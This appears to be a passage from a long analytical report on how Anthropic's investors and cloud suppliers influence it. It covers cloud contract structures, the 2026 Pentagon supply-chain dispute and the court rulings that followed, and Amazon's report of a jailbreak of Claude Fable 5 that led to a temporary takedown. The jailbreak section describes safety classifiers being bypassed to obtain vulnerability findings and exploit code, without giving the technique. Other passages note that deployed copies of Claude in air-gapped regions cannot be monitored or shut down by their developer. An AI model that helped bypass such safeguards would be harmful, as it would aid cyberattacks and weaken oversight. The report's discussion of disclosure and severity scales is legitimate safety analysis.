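An Air Force office that wants Claude to summarize secret documents needs a copy of Claude running inside a classified cloud region, and it can order the computing from Amazon under JWCC, the Pentagon's cloud contract. Agencies often go through a software contractor. In November 2024, for instance, Anthropic, Amazon and Palantir announced that US intelligence and defense agencies could use Claude through Palantir's software on Amazon's cloud.

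At least three sets of terms then apply, and a fourth applies if a contractor is involved. The table shows the usual arrangement, though a classified contract may differ.

| Contract between | What it covers | Who can stop access under it |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon and Amazon | Computing, storage and security | The Pentagon can stop ordering; Amazon can suspend service only as the contract allows |
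| The customer and Anthropic | What the customer may do with Claude | Anthropic can end the customer's right to use the model |
| Anthropic and Amazon | Hosting, fees and the versions on offer | Either company can withdraw Claude, subject to their agreement |
| The customer and a software contractor | The finished product | The contractor can switch to another model |

Amazon can't loosen Anthropic's usage policy, because the permission to use Claude comes from Anthropic. But Amazon runs the machines, and its classified regions have no connection to the public internet, so Anthropic presumably can't shut down a copy of Claude there or monitor its use. If Anthropic decided that a military unit had broken its rules, it could revoke the unit's permission and refuse to supply newer versions, but it would need help from Amazon, the contractor or the military to stop the existing copy from running.

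Amazon's conflict of interest would be sharpest if Anthropic asked it to cut off a military unit, because Amazon would have to disappoint either Anthropic or the Pentagon. Amazon could delay, or ask for proof that Anthropic had no clearance to collect, without any change to the usage policy. A limit on military use therefore depends on whether the company running the computers is willing to enforce it. Anthropic would be better protected if its hosting agreement obliged Amazon to act on such a request, but that agreement is private.

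The government can shut off access more directly. After a supply-chain risk designation, officials can forbid defense customers to use Claude, regardless of what the other contracts allow. The cloud companies kept selling Claude to their other customers after the 2026 designation.

They could also have dropped it, or steered customers toward another model. Amazon offers its own Nova models beside Claude, and FTC staff found that at least one cloud company tracked how often customers chose its own models over other developers' models. If the three clouds had equal shares of Anthropic's cloud sales, each would handle about a sixth of its revenue, or some $11 billion a year. Most commercial customers could move to another cloud or buy from Anthropic directly, with some inconvenience. Customers with secret data have far fewer alternatives, so Amazon has the most leverage over sales to them, which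 are the smallest part of Anthropic's sales.

### What holds the suppliers back

No public evidence shows a supplier using a compute contract, a funding condition or a sales channel to press a lab over its safety rules. Zinner points out that the contracts in the final prospectus establish rights but don't show that anyone has used them for pressure. The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because a private hint would leave no record, and a cautious lab might back down without even a hint.

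The suppliers also need Anthropic. Its $110 billion minimum equals about 19% of the $578 billion of future business that Amazon's cloud had under contract at the end of September, according to Sean. But Amazon would not have to leave the computers idle if Anthropic left. FTC staff found internal documents in which one cloud company told its managers that it could resell or use any computers it built for its partner. This is probably still true, because computing remains scarce.

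Amazon would find it harder to replace Anthropic as a partner in designing chips. Anthropic tests Trainium and suggests improvements, and a leading lab's use of the chip helps persuade other customers to try it. One participant in the FTC study estimated that such joint work had improved the chips' performance for their price.

Anthropic's cash also protects it. Mowshowitz calculates that the company had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion. According to Zinner, it then kept about $117 billion from the listing and the private share sale. The remaining cash and these proceeds together are about three and a half times the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic could still meet those commitments if Google, Amazon and AMD withheld all $27.5 billion of their remaining conditional funding.

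The cash covers only a little over a quarter of the full $900 billion, and future revenue has to pay for the rest. If revenue fell sharply, Anthropic would still owe the cloud companies their minimum payments, and might have to ask them to reduce or delay those payments. The cloud companies could then ask for something in return. A severe government sanction could cause such a fall, so Anthropic might most need these concessions while it was fighting the Pentagon.

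## What investors did in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, because the company would not drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic's cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are all military contractors, so the announcement gave them a much stronger reason to pressure the company than their defense revenue had. Anthropic kept both limits. News reports and court filings describe some of what its investors did during the dispute.

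### From a $200 million contract to an ultimatum

The fullest public account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business* (2026) found in contracting records that the Pentagon paid Anthropic only $2 million in 2025.

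Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce these limits.

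In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked for a clause allowing it, its contractors and its subcontractors to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to drop two of them. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered his department to put similar language in every contract for AI services, so Anthropic was now asking for an exception to a general rule.

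Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December 4 to March 4. The emails became public at the end of June, according to Constantin's *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* (2026). Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

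Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's capabilities and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. These threats seem inconsistent, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to buy and the second that the government can't do without it. Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept the Pentagon's demand.

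### The Pentagon's case against exceptions

The Pentagon mainly argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. In a statement quoted in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026), the Pentagon objected to a vendor inserting itself "into the chain of command." Unlike Anthropic's executives, elected officials answer to voters and courts for what the military does. It is odd for a company's terms of service to forbid a use that Congress has left legal.

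Michael also made the case in a podcast interview, transcribed in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* by the military blogger CDR Salamander (2026). He said he had found 25 pages of restrictions in the contracts he inherited, including a ban on using Claude to defend against missiles. He pointed out that Boeing does not tell the Air Force where it may fly a plane. He also said that when he asked Anthropic what would happen if a Chinese hypersonic missile left the military two minutes to respond, he was told to call the company. Anthropic later denied this, he said. In a court declaration, he described a similar exchange at the December 4 meeting, where he said Anthropic's leaders wanted the Pentagon to call in real time for an exception to one of their limits.

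A commander shouldn't have to phone a software company during a missile attack, but by February Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions, so most of the 25 pages no longer mattered. Of the remaining limits, the comparison with Boeing works better against the one on mass surveillance than the one on autonomous weapons. Aircraft makers do tell buyers what their planes can't safely do, and Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mostly about what its technology couldn't safely do. Its objection to mass surveillance was based more on a view of what the law should forbid, which is usually for legislators to decide.

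The Pentagon also worried about depending on Anthropic. Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI system that could run in its classified cloud, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026). Michael said he needed time to bring in other vendors. He was also alarmed that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, apparently the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

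These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from another company, and Judge Lin's order accepts that it may choose any AI vendor, but they are much weaker reasons to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic.

### A ban that would have reached the suppliers

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour and a half later, Hegseth announced on X that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic." OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

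Hegseth's post, read literally, prohibited military contractors from renting computers to Anthropic, selling it chips, reselling Claude and probably investing more money in the company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would each have had to stop doing business with either Anthropic or the military. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, told Bloomberg that barring Anthropic from dealing with such companies would be "a death blow." Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that Nvidia, Amazon and Google would have to sell their stakes.

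If Amazon owned roughly the same share of Anthropic in February as at the listing, its stake was worth about $55 billion at that month's valuation of $380 billion. That is about 200 times Amazon's annual defense revenue in Washington Technology's ranking, so on those figures alone Amazon should have kept its stake and given up its military business. But a company that openly defied Hegseth might have lost much more than its defense contracts. Microsoft had committed only $5 billion to Anthropic, so it would have been more likely than Amazon to choose the Pentagon.

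The threat gave investors with no military business a reason to want a settlement too. If there was a 5% chance that Anthropic's suppliers would all obey the ban and leave the company worthless, the expected loss to shareholders would be $19 billion. Amazon's part would be about $2.8 billion, equal to ten years of its defense revenue. A venture capital fund that owned 1% of Anthropic would have an expected loss of $190 million, even if it had never sold anything to the military.

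The ban therefore affected investors mainly through the value of their stakes in Anthropic. Keeping the limits had become expensive for Anthropic itself, so any shareholder might have wanted Amodei to compromise.

The formal order was narrower. On March 4 Anthropic received notice that Hegseth had designated it under two laws, sections 3252 and 4713. Section 3252 lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from certain sensitive computer systems used for national security. Section 4713, from a 2018 law, covers much more information technology, but as TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) explains, it applies only to products that a contractor uses to perform a contract the order covers. Neither designation stopped Amazon from renting computers to Anthropic for its commercial customers.

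| Government action | What it prohibited | What it meant for a cloud supplier | Where it stood in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, February 27 | Federal agencies' use of Anthropic's technology | Lost sales of Claude to agencies | Ruled unlawful in August |
| Hegseth's post, February 27 | Any business between military contractors and Anthropic | A choice between Anthropic and the military | Ruled unlawful in August |
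| Section 3252 designation, March 3 | Anthropic's products in national security systems | Keep Claude out of that work | Set aside in August |
| Section 4713 designation, March 3 | Anthropic's products in a wider range of Pentagon procurement | Keep Claude out of that work | In force, with a rehearing request pending |

Amodei told customers on March 5 that the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts. Microsoft's lawyers reached a similar conclusion, and the company announced that it could keep working with Anthropic outside defense. So the suppliers faced what looked like a total ban for less than a week, from February 27 to March 5. At a hearing on March 24, a government lawyer told Judge Lin that Hegseth's post had no legal force, according to *When the court said Orwellian*, an account on the Effective Altruism Forum.

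Some companies pulled back anyway, which shows that a threat can do damage before anyone tests whether it is legal, and sometimes after. Lockheed Martin said it would follow the government's direction and use other models. Palantir, which had built Claude into a military targeting and planning platform called Maven, had to remove it from that work. Another partner replaced Claude on a non-defense contract with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it.

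### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts, because only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review designations under the 2018 law. On March 26 Judge Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation. On April 8, while the United States was fighting Iran, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies during a war.

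In her final ruling on August 27, Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and had denied the company a chance to respond first. Michael had warned in his original memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior in the middle of an operation. By August, neither side disputed that Anthropic could not reach a copy of Claude once the military had installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

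The emails also hurt the government's case. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Judge Lin found this hard to reconcile with his description of Anthropic as a hostile company and an unacceptable threat. She also ruled that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors' other dealings with Anthropic. She called the ban a secondary boycott, which means pressuring a company by targeting those who do business with it.

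The D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation on September 25 by a vote of two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail. Section 3252 refers to an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, but the majority held that section 4713, enacted in 2018, covers the risk that anyone might manipulate a product so that it stops working as the buyer needs. The test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic could not alter a copy already in use, but it would train every new version, and the Pentagon would eventually need one.

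The majority disagreed with Judge Lin about motive, not about her reading of section 3252. It concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. Both explanations have some support. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and ideology on X, but he had also demanded the term before Amodei publicly refused it. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that Congress was worried about deceptive sabotage, whereas Anthropic had openly enforced a restriction the government disliked.

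On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20. That day, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018. The section 4713 designation therefore remained in force in late November.

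Even a win in court might not bring back much military business. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, and he expected it to finish by the end of that month (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

### What Amazon, Microsoft and the venture firms did

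Most of what is known about the private talks comes from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters in the first week. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported on March 5 that Amodei had discussed the dispute with several large investors and partners, including Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Two people confirmed this, but neither described what Jassy wanted. He may have urged Amodei to compromise, offered his support or asked how the ban would affect Amazon. Amazon did not respond to Reuters' questions.

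The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq also contacted Anthropic's executives and discussed possible solutions with other investors. Some investors called people they knew in the Trump administration to try to ease tensions. According to Reuters' sources, these talks focused on preventing a ban on all military contractors using Anthropic's products. None of the sources described an investor asking Anthropic to accept autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

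Some investors complained to Reuters that Amodei had antagonized Pentagon officials when he should have cultivated them, and one person called it "an ego and diplomacy problem." But some investors thought he could no longer be seen to give in, since that would alienate employees and the many customers who had come to Anthropic because of his stance.

Several investors told Bloomberg that many venture capitalists had kept quiet, even when they disagreed with Amodei, because he had firm control of the company. Anthropic was also the most valuable holding in many of their portfolios, and they did not want to damage the relationship. One anonymous backer worried that the company would look hostile and anti-American. Others supported Anthropic whatever it decided, and some of them noted that the government brought in little money.

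Amazon and Nvidia's trade group, the Information Technology Industry Council, publicly expressed concern in a letter dated March 4 about using a supply-chain risk designation to settle a procurement dispute. The letter did not name Anthropic. Apple and OpenAI were also members, so the council was speaking for competitors and customers as well as investors. Amazon and Nvidia might have asked for the letter or merely not objected to it.

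Microsoft went further and filed a court brief under its own name on March 10, asking Judge Lin to pause the section 3252 designation for existing contracts (Microsoft, 2026). It described itself as a major military contractor that had built Anthropic's technology into products it sold to the Pentagon. In its statement of interest, Microsoft explained this partnership but did not mention the $5 billion it had committed to invest in Anthropic a few months earlier.

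Microsoft complained mainly about cost and confusion. The Pentagon had given its own offices six months to replace Claude, but contractors had to act immediately. Microsoft would have to find every product that used Claude, rebuild some of them and perhaps renegotiate its contracts. It also warned that companies would become warier of working with the government if an ordinary contract dispute could lead the government to treat a partner as a national security threat.

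Microsoft's brief comes close to endorsing Anthropic's limits. It opposed using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and letting "autonomous machines" start a war without a human decision. The first position matches Anthropic's limit, but the second is much weaker than Anthropic's, because it would allow a weapon to choose and kill its own targets in a war that humans had started. Microsoft wanted time for the two sides to negotiate or for contractors to make an orderly switch, and it did not ask the judge to protect either limit.

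Microsoft spoke up even though its much larger stake in OpenAI meant that it would gain when military work moved there from Anthropic. It had products to protect, and it could easily imagine a future administration using the same power against another of its partners.

In Washington, the Information Technology Industry Council joined TechNet and two other trade groups in a brief supporting Anthropic. They went further than Microsoft by arguing that the government had probably violated Anthropic's right to free speech, partly by trying to make it change Claude. The docket published by Clearinghouse does not list Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Nvidia under their own names among those who filed briefs in that court. Some Google and OpenAI employees filed a brief in a personal capacity. A group of smaller investors and foundations, including the Nathan Cummings Foundation, also filed one, but the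 docket does not show whether any of them owned Anthropic stock.

Google's management is missing from these accounts. Like Amazon and Microsoft, Google kept selling Claude outside defense work.

### Whether investors restrained Anthropic or protected it

If investors restrained Anthropic, the effect is easier to see in how the company talked about the dispute than in the terms it insisted on. On March 4 a news site published an internal memo in which Amodei had called OpenAI's safety arrangements with the Pentagon "safety theater" and suggested that the administration was punishing Anthropic for not praising Trump. He apologized the next day and wrote that escalation was not in Anthropic's interest. The frustrated investors wanted to hear this, but the memo had embarrassed the company in the middle of a negotiation, and Amodei might well have apologized without any investor asking.

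Anthropic may also have made some concession on the contract. It sent the Pentagon a new draft in the first days of March, while investors were pressing for a settlement, and Michael thought the two sides were close. Judge Lin's order does not reproduce the draft, so Anthropic could have softened the wording of a limit without abandoning it. Even if it did, Hegseth's threat was reason enough to do so without pressure from investors. The released emails can't show whether investors influenced the draft, because they are between Amodei and Michael, and an investor who wanted a concession would have spoken to Amodei privately.

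Anthropic made its larger concession, giving up most of its other restrictions, during the earlier talks about GenAI.mil. No investor is known to have asked for it. The company was trying to win a wider deployment with an important customer, a common reason to loosen contract terms.

The evidence that investors protected Anthropic is more public, but their help was also more self-interested. Microsoft and the trade groups opposed the designation, and Judge Lin quoted the trade groups on the damage to contractors when she ruled for Anthropic. Their help probably did not decide the case, since most of her reasoning concerns Hegseth's statements and the weakness of the government's evidence. The D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic despite a brief from the same groups.

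New deals with its suppliers probably helped Anthropic more than the briefs did. Google signed its computing contract in March and Amazon promised to invest billions of dollars more in April, within weeks of the designation, though both could have waited until the dispute was over. This is the best evidence that they did not use their contracts to force a change in the limits. It is not evidence that they agreed with the limits, because Claude was selling extremely well and they wanted the revenue. In June, Amazon also went to the government with a concern about Anthropic's models.

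A mixture of the two readings fits best. The investors wanted the ban lifted and didn't much mind how. Some tried to calm Amodei down, and others opposed the designation. They had little to lose by opposing it once their lawyers had concluded that the formal order didn't affect most of their business with Anthropic.

Investors' worries did not get Anthropic to give up either limit, even during a week when the company's survival seemed to be in doubt. Investors might still have been able to change its policy by threatening to withhold money or computers, which none is known to have done. They also had little Pentagon revenue to protect. Anthropic had received $2 million from the Pentagon in 2025, and in early March more than a million people were signing up for Claude each day. Amodei was also hard to remove, partly because the Long-Term Benefit Trust could elect most of the board.

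The suppliers never had to choose between Anthropic and the military. If Hegseth's ban had taken legal effect, Microsoft would have had good reason to leave, and Amazon could have stayed only by risking its relationship with the whole federal government. Amodei would then have had to choose between keeping two contract terms and keeping the computers that Claude runs on. Nobody knows how he or Jassy would have acted.

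The September ruling makes a milder version of that problem more likely at other labs. The Pentagon can now designate a supplier under the 2018 law without showing that the supplier had a bad motive, unless the full court or the Supreme Court overturns the decision. Judge Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same treatment. An investor in that lab would know of this risk before the lab signed a military contract, and could raise it while staff were still drafting the usage policy. If the lab dropped a limit at that stage, the limit would never come up in negotiations with the Pentagon or in court.

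## Amazon's warning to the government about Anthropic's models

In June 2026, while Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court, Amazon's researchers found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's newest public model, Claude Fable 5. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told senior government officials about it. About a day later, the government limited foreign access to Fable 5 and to a less restricted version, Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline for everyone. Amazon had no vote at Anthropic, and none of Anthropic's directors or trustees is known to have wanted the models withdrawn.

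### From the finding to the shutdown

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Only a small group of security partners received Mythos 5. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look useful for a cyberattack. A technique for getting past such safeguards is called a jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

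*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what Jassy did. On Thursday, June 11, he brought up the finding during a scheduled call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day.

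Cai and Haslett (2026) reported in Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* that senior officials met on Friday morning and that Dario Amodei then joined three calls with them. He argued that the bypass was narrow and much less dangerous than one that defeated all the safeguards. Axios reported in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that, according to an Anthropic source, officials called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down.

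At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before letting any foreign national use either model. US export rules treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even inside the United States, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. The order restricted only foreigners in theory, but a US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that when Amodei called Lutnick to say the models would have to go offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

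Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend. The same official said the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing group, rejected Anthropic's first changes as inadequate. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1, after about 18 days offline.

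### What the companies and the press say about Amazon's part

The Information, a technology news site, first reported Jassy's calls. According to GeekWire, the *Wall Street Journal* added that he had told Bessent and others that Amazon's researchers had used Fable 5 to get information useful in cyberattacks. Reuters cited one source, who described Jassy more generally as one of several technology leaders who had raised security concerns, in a story carried by Arab News, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026).

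Amazon has not confirmed any of this. Its spokesperson told several outlets that governments often "seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that Amazon keeps those discussions private, which suggests that the government asked first. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions also told Cai and Haslett that Amazon was answering a request for feedback. But Herrera and Nolan's sources, who were also familiar with Amazon, said Jassy raised the matter himself. Both accounts could be true if officials had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model earlier in the week.

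It is also unclear whether Amazon told Anthropic first. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic" and place this before Jassy's call, but give neither a date nor a source. Anthropic had the report by Friday night, when it discussed the contents in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) without saying who had sent the report or when. If the report arrived on Wednesday, Anthropic had a day to respond before Jassy spoke to the White House, but if it arrived on Friday, Anthropic had no chance to fix the problem before officials were demanding that it withdraw the model.

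Other companies also complained. Axios reported that at least five besides Amazon called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, while GeekWire, relaying the same report, counted Amazon among the five. Neither outlet named the other companies. Their names would help in judging the warnings, since one from a competitor such as OpenAI would look very different from one from a bank.

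Anthropic considers the finding minor. It says several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but two outside experts reached similar ones. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, to whom Anthropic had shown the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, told the *Wall Street Journal* that what Amazon had obtained was far from dangerous.

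Anthropic also says that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with the US official's account of CAISI rejecting the first fixes, unless CAISI thought the safeguards were strong overall but wanted this gap closed. Based on the public evidence, Amazon found a real weakness, but it gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere.

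### What officials say moved them

A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof." Others focused more on Amodei's response. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak, according to Albergotti (2026) in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused.

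Some of the officials' reasons had nothing to do with Amazon. Albergotti's source said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that nobody had mentioned this during the talks about the jailbreak. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that the administration had already threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, over a foreign telecom company's access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan summarize *Washington Post* reporting that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

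In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control office, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He said the government had made its own evaluation of the risks, and he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had contacted the White House. The government did know something about the model already, because it had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. But it had only about a day to evaluate Amazon's finding before Lutnick sent the letter. Kessler also had reason to play down the call, because an order based on one investor's complaint would be harder to defend.

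Amazon's warning probably explains the timing of the shutdown. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times about the June 9 release and that the government had not objected. The government shut the model down three days after the release and one day after hearing from Jassy. However, some agencies already wanted controls and distrusted Anthropic, so a similar report from another credible company might have had the same effect.

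### How an investor without a vote helped stop a release

Amazon's shares gave it no power over Anthropic's releases. It could have complained to Anthropic alone, but Amodei might have told Jassy what he told Bessent, that the flaw was minor. The government could overrule Amodei quickly. Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export license. Kessler told the committee that such a letter doesn't require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications.

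Few shareholders could do what Amazon did. Amazon has security researchers who can test a leading model within two days of its release, and it was one of the first 12 companies to which Anthropic gave Mythos in April. Its chief executive also talks to the White House as a normal part of business. A venture capital fund with the same stake would have had no finding to report and more trouble getting the Treasury Secretary's attention.

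The common-ownership model does not include outsiders who can overrule a company's managers, so it does not account for this kind of influence. Anthropic's voting structure did not protect the company, because it had to obey the order regardless of who elected its board.

Amazon's warning led to tighter rules, although people who worry about strategic investors usually expect them to push a lab to loosen its rules. The public lost access to Fable 5 for about 18 days, and the model returned with safeguards that block more requests. That might please people who want labs to be more cautious, especially if the next jailbreak is serious. But good safety governance also requires somebody to weigh the evidence before withdrawing a model from hundreds of millions of people, and the government published no standard for how serious a flaw had to be to justify withdrawing a model.

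The episode doesn't show that Amazon could use the same route to remove a limit on military use. Jassy knew something about Fable 5 that officials apparently didn't, but the Pentagon knew exactly which uses Anthropic had refused. The more indirect risk is that officials who resented a lab's military limits could treat a real but minor security flaw as grounds for punishing it, and an investor could report the flaw without intending that result. Sacks denied that the Pentagon dispute had anything to do with the June order. Herrera and Nolan report that the dispute had made Trump's technology officials more hostile to Anthropic, and they think Jassy almost certainly knew about the tension.

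### Why Amazon might have done it

The shutdown also removed Fable 5 from Amazon's cloud, and the order threatened the value of Amazon's stake in Anthropic. If Amazon owned about as much of Anthropic in June as at the listing, every 1% fall from the $965 billion valuation would have reduced the stake's value by $1.4 billion, or about five years of Amazon's defense revenue in Washington Technology's ranking. Fortune (2026) calculated that Anthropic accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter.

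These losses make rivalry an unlikely motive. A customer who wanted the most capable model would probably have replaced Claude with a model from OpenAI or Google, not with Amazon's Nova, and Amazon's smaller stake in OpenAI would have made up for only part of its loss. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading lab's models. That doesn't sound like an attempt to single out Anthropic, although strict controls on all the most capable models might still help a company with weaker models.

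Amazon may have thought it had a duty to report a dangerous flaw. Its cloud hosts many companies that hackers might attack, so it had reason to take a jailbreak seriously. Security researchers usually tell a product's maker first and allow time for a fix before telling others. Amazon may have told Anthropic first, but it can't have allowed much time for a fix, because Jassy spoke to officials two days after the release. No public account mentions a law or contract that required him to do so. The finding also seems too modest to justify the hurry, though Amazon may not have known yet that weaker models could do the same things.

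Amazon's desire to protect its standing with the government would explain the hurry better. Suppose officials asked Amazon about Fable 5, Amazon kept quiet about a jailbreak, and hackers later used it against a bank. The damage to Amazon would go far beyond its military contracts. Telling officials was safer for Amazon even if it caused Anthropic some trouble, and Jassy may not have expected them to go as far as they did. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon then stayed out of the negotiations between Anthropic and the government. This explanation fits the known facts best, though Amazon may also have been sincerely worried about security.

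Amazon's records could settle much of this. A message asking Anthropic for a fix, dated before Jassy's call, would support the idea that Amazon was following normal security practice. A written request from the government would show that Amazon hadn't volunteered the information, and it would matter whether the request also covered other labs' models. The best test of rivalry as a motive would be how Amazon treated its own products. If its researchers tried the technique on Nova, found the same weakness and reported only Fable 5, rivalry would become much more plausible. Jassy's notes might also show whether he asked Bessent for a fix, asked for a withdrawal or made no specific request.

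### New rules for reporting jailbreaks

Anthropic worked with Amazon to review the report during the shutdown. Afterwards it began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other security partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic's published draft has five levels, from 0 to 4. A jailbreak's score depends on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new normally scores 0, however it rates on the other factors.

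By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would have received that score, or close to it, in June. The draft therefore includes the argument that Anthropic made to officials and lost. The rule is still sensible, because blocking one model achieves little if attackers can get the same help from another. With an agreed scale, Jassy could have given Bessent a rating along with the warning, and Anthropic could have disputed the rating using known criteria.

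Anthropic also opened a program on HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit jailbreaks of Fable 5. It promised to notify the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. If Anthropic keeps these promises, officials will more often know about a flaw before an investor warns them, and the warning will influence them less.

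Neither of Anthropic's posts about the new arrangements includes a commitment by Amazon to tell Anthropic before telling the government, or to wait for a fix. A lab that wanted such a commitment could make it a condition of early access to its models. But a rule that kept a partner from warning officials about a truly dangerous jailbreak would be worse than no rule, so any waiting period would need an exception for emergencies.

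## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

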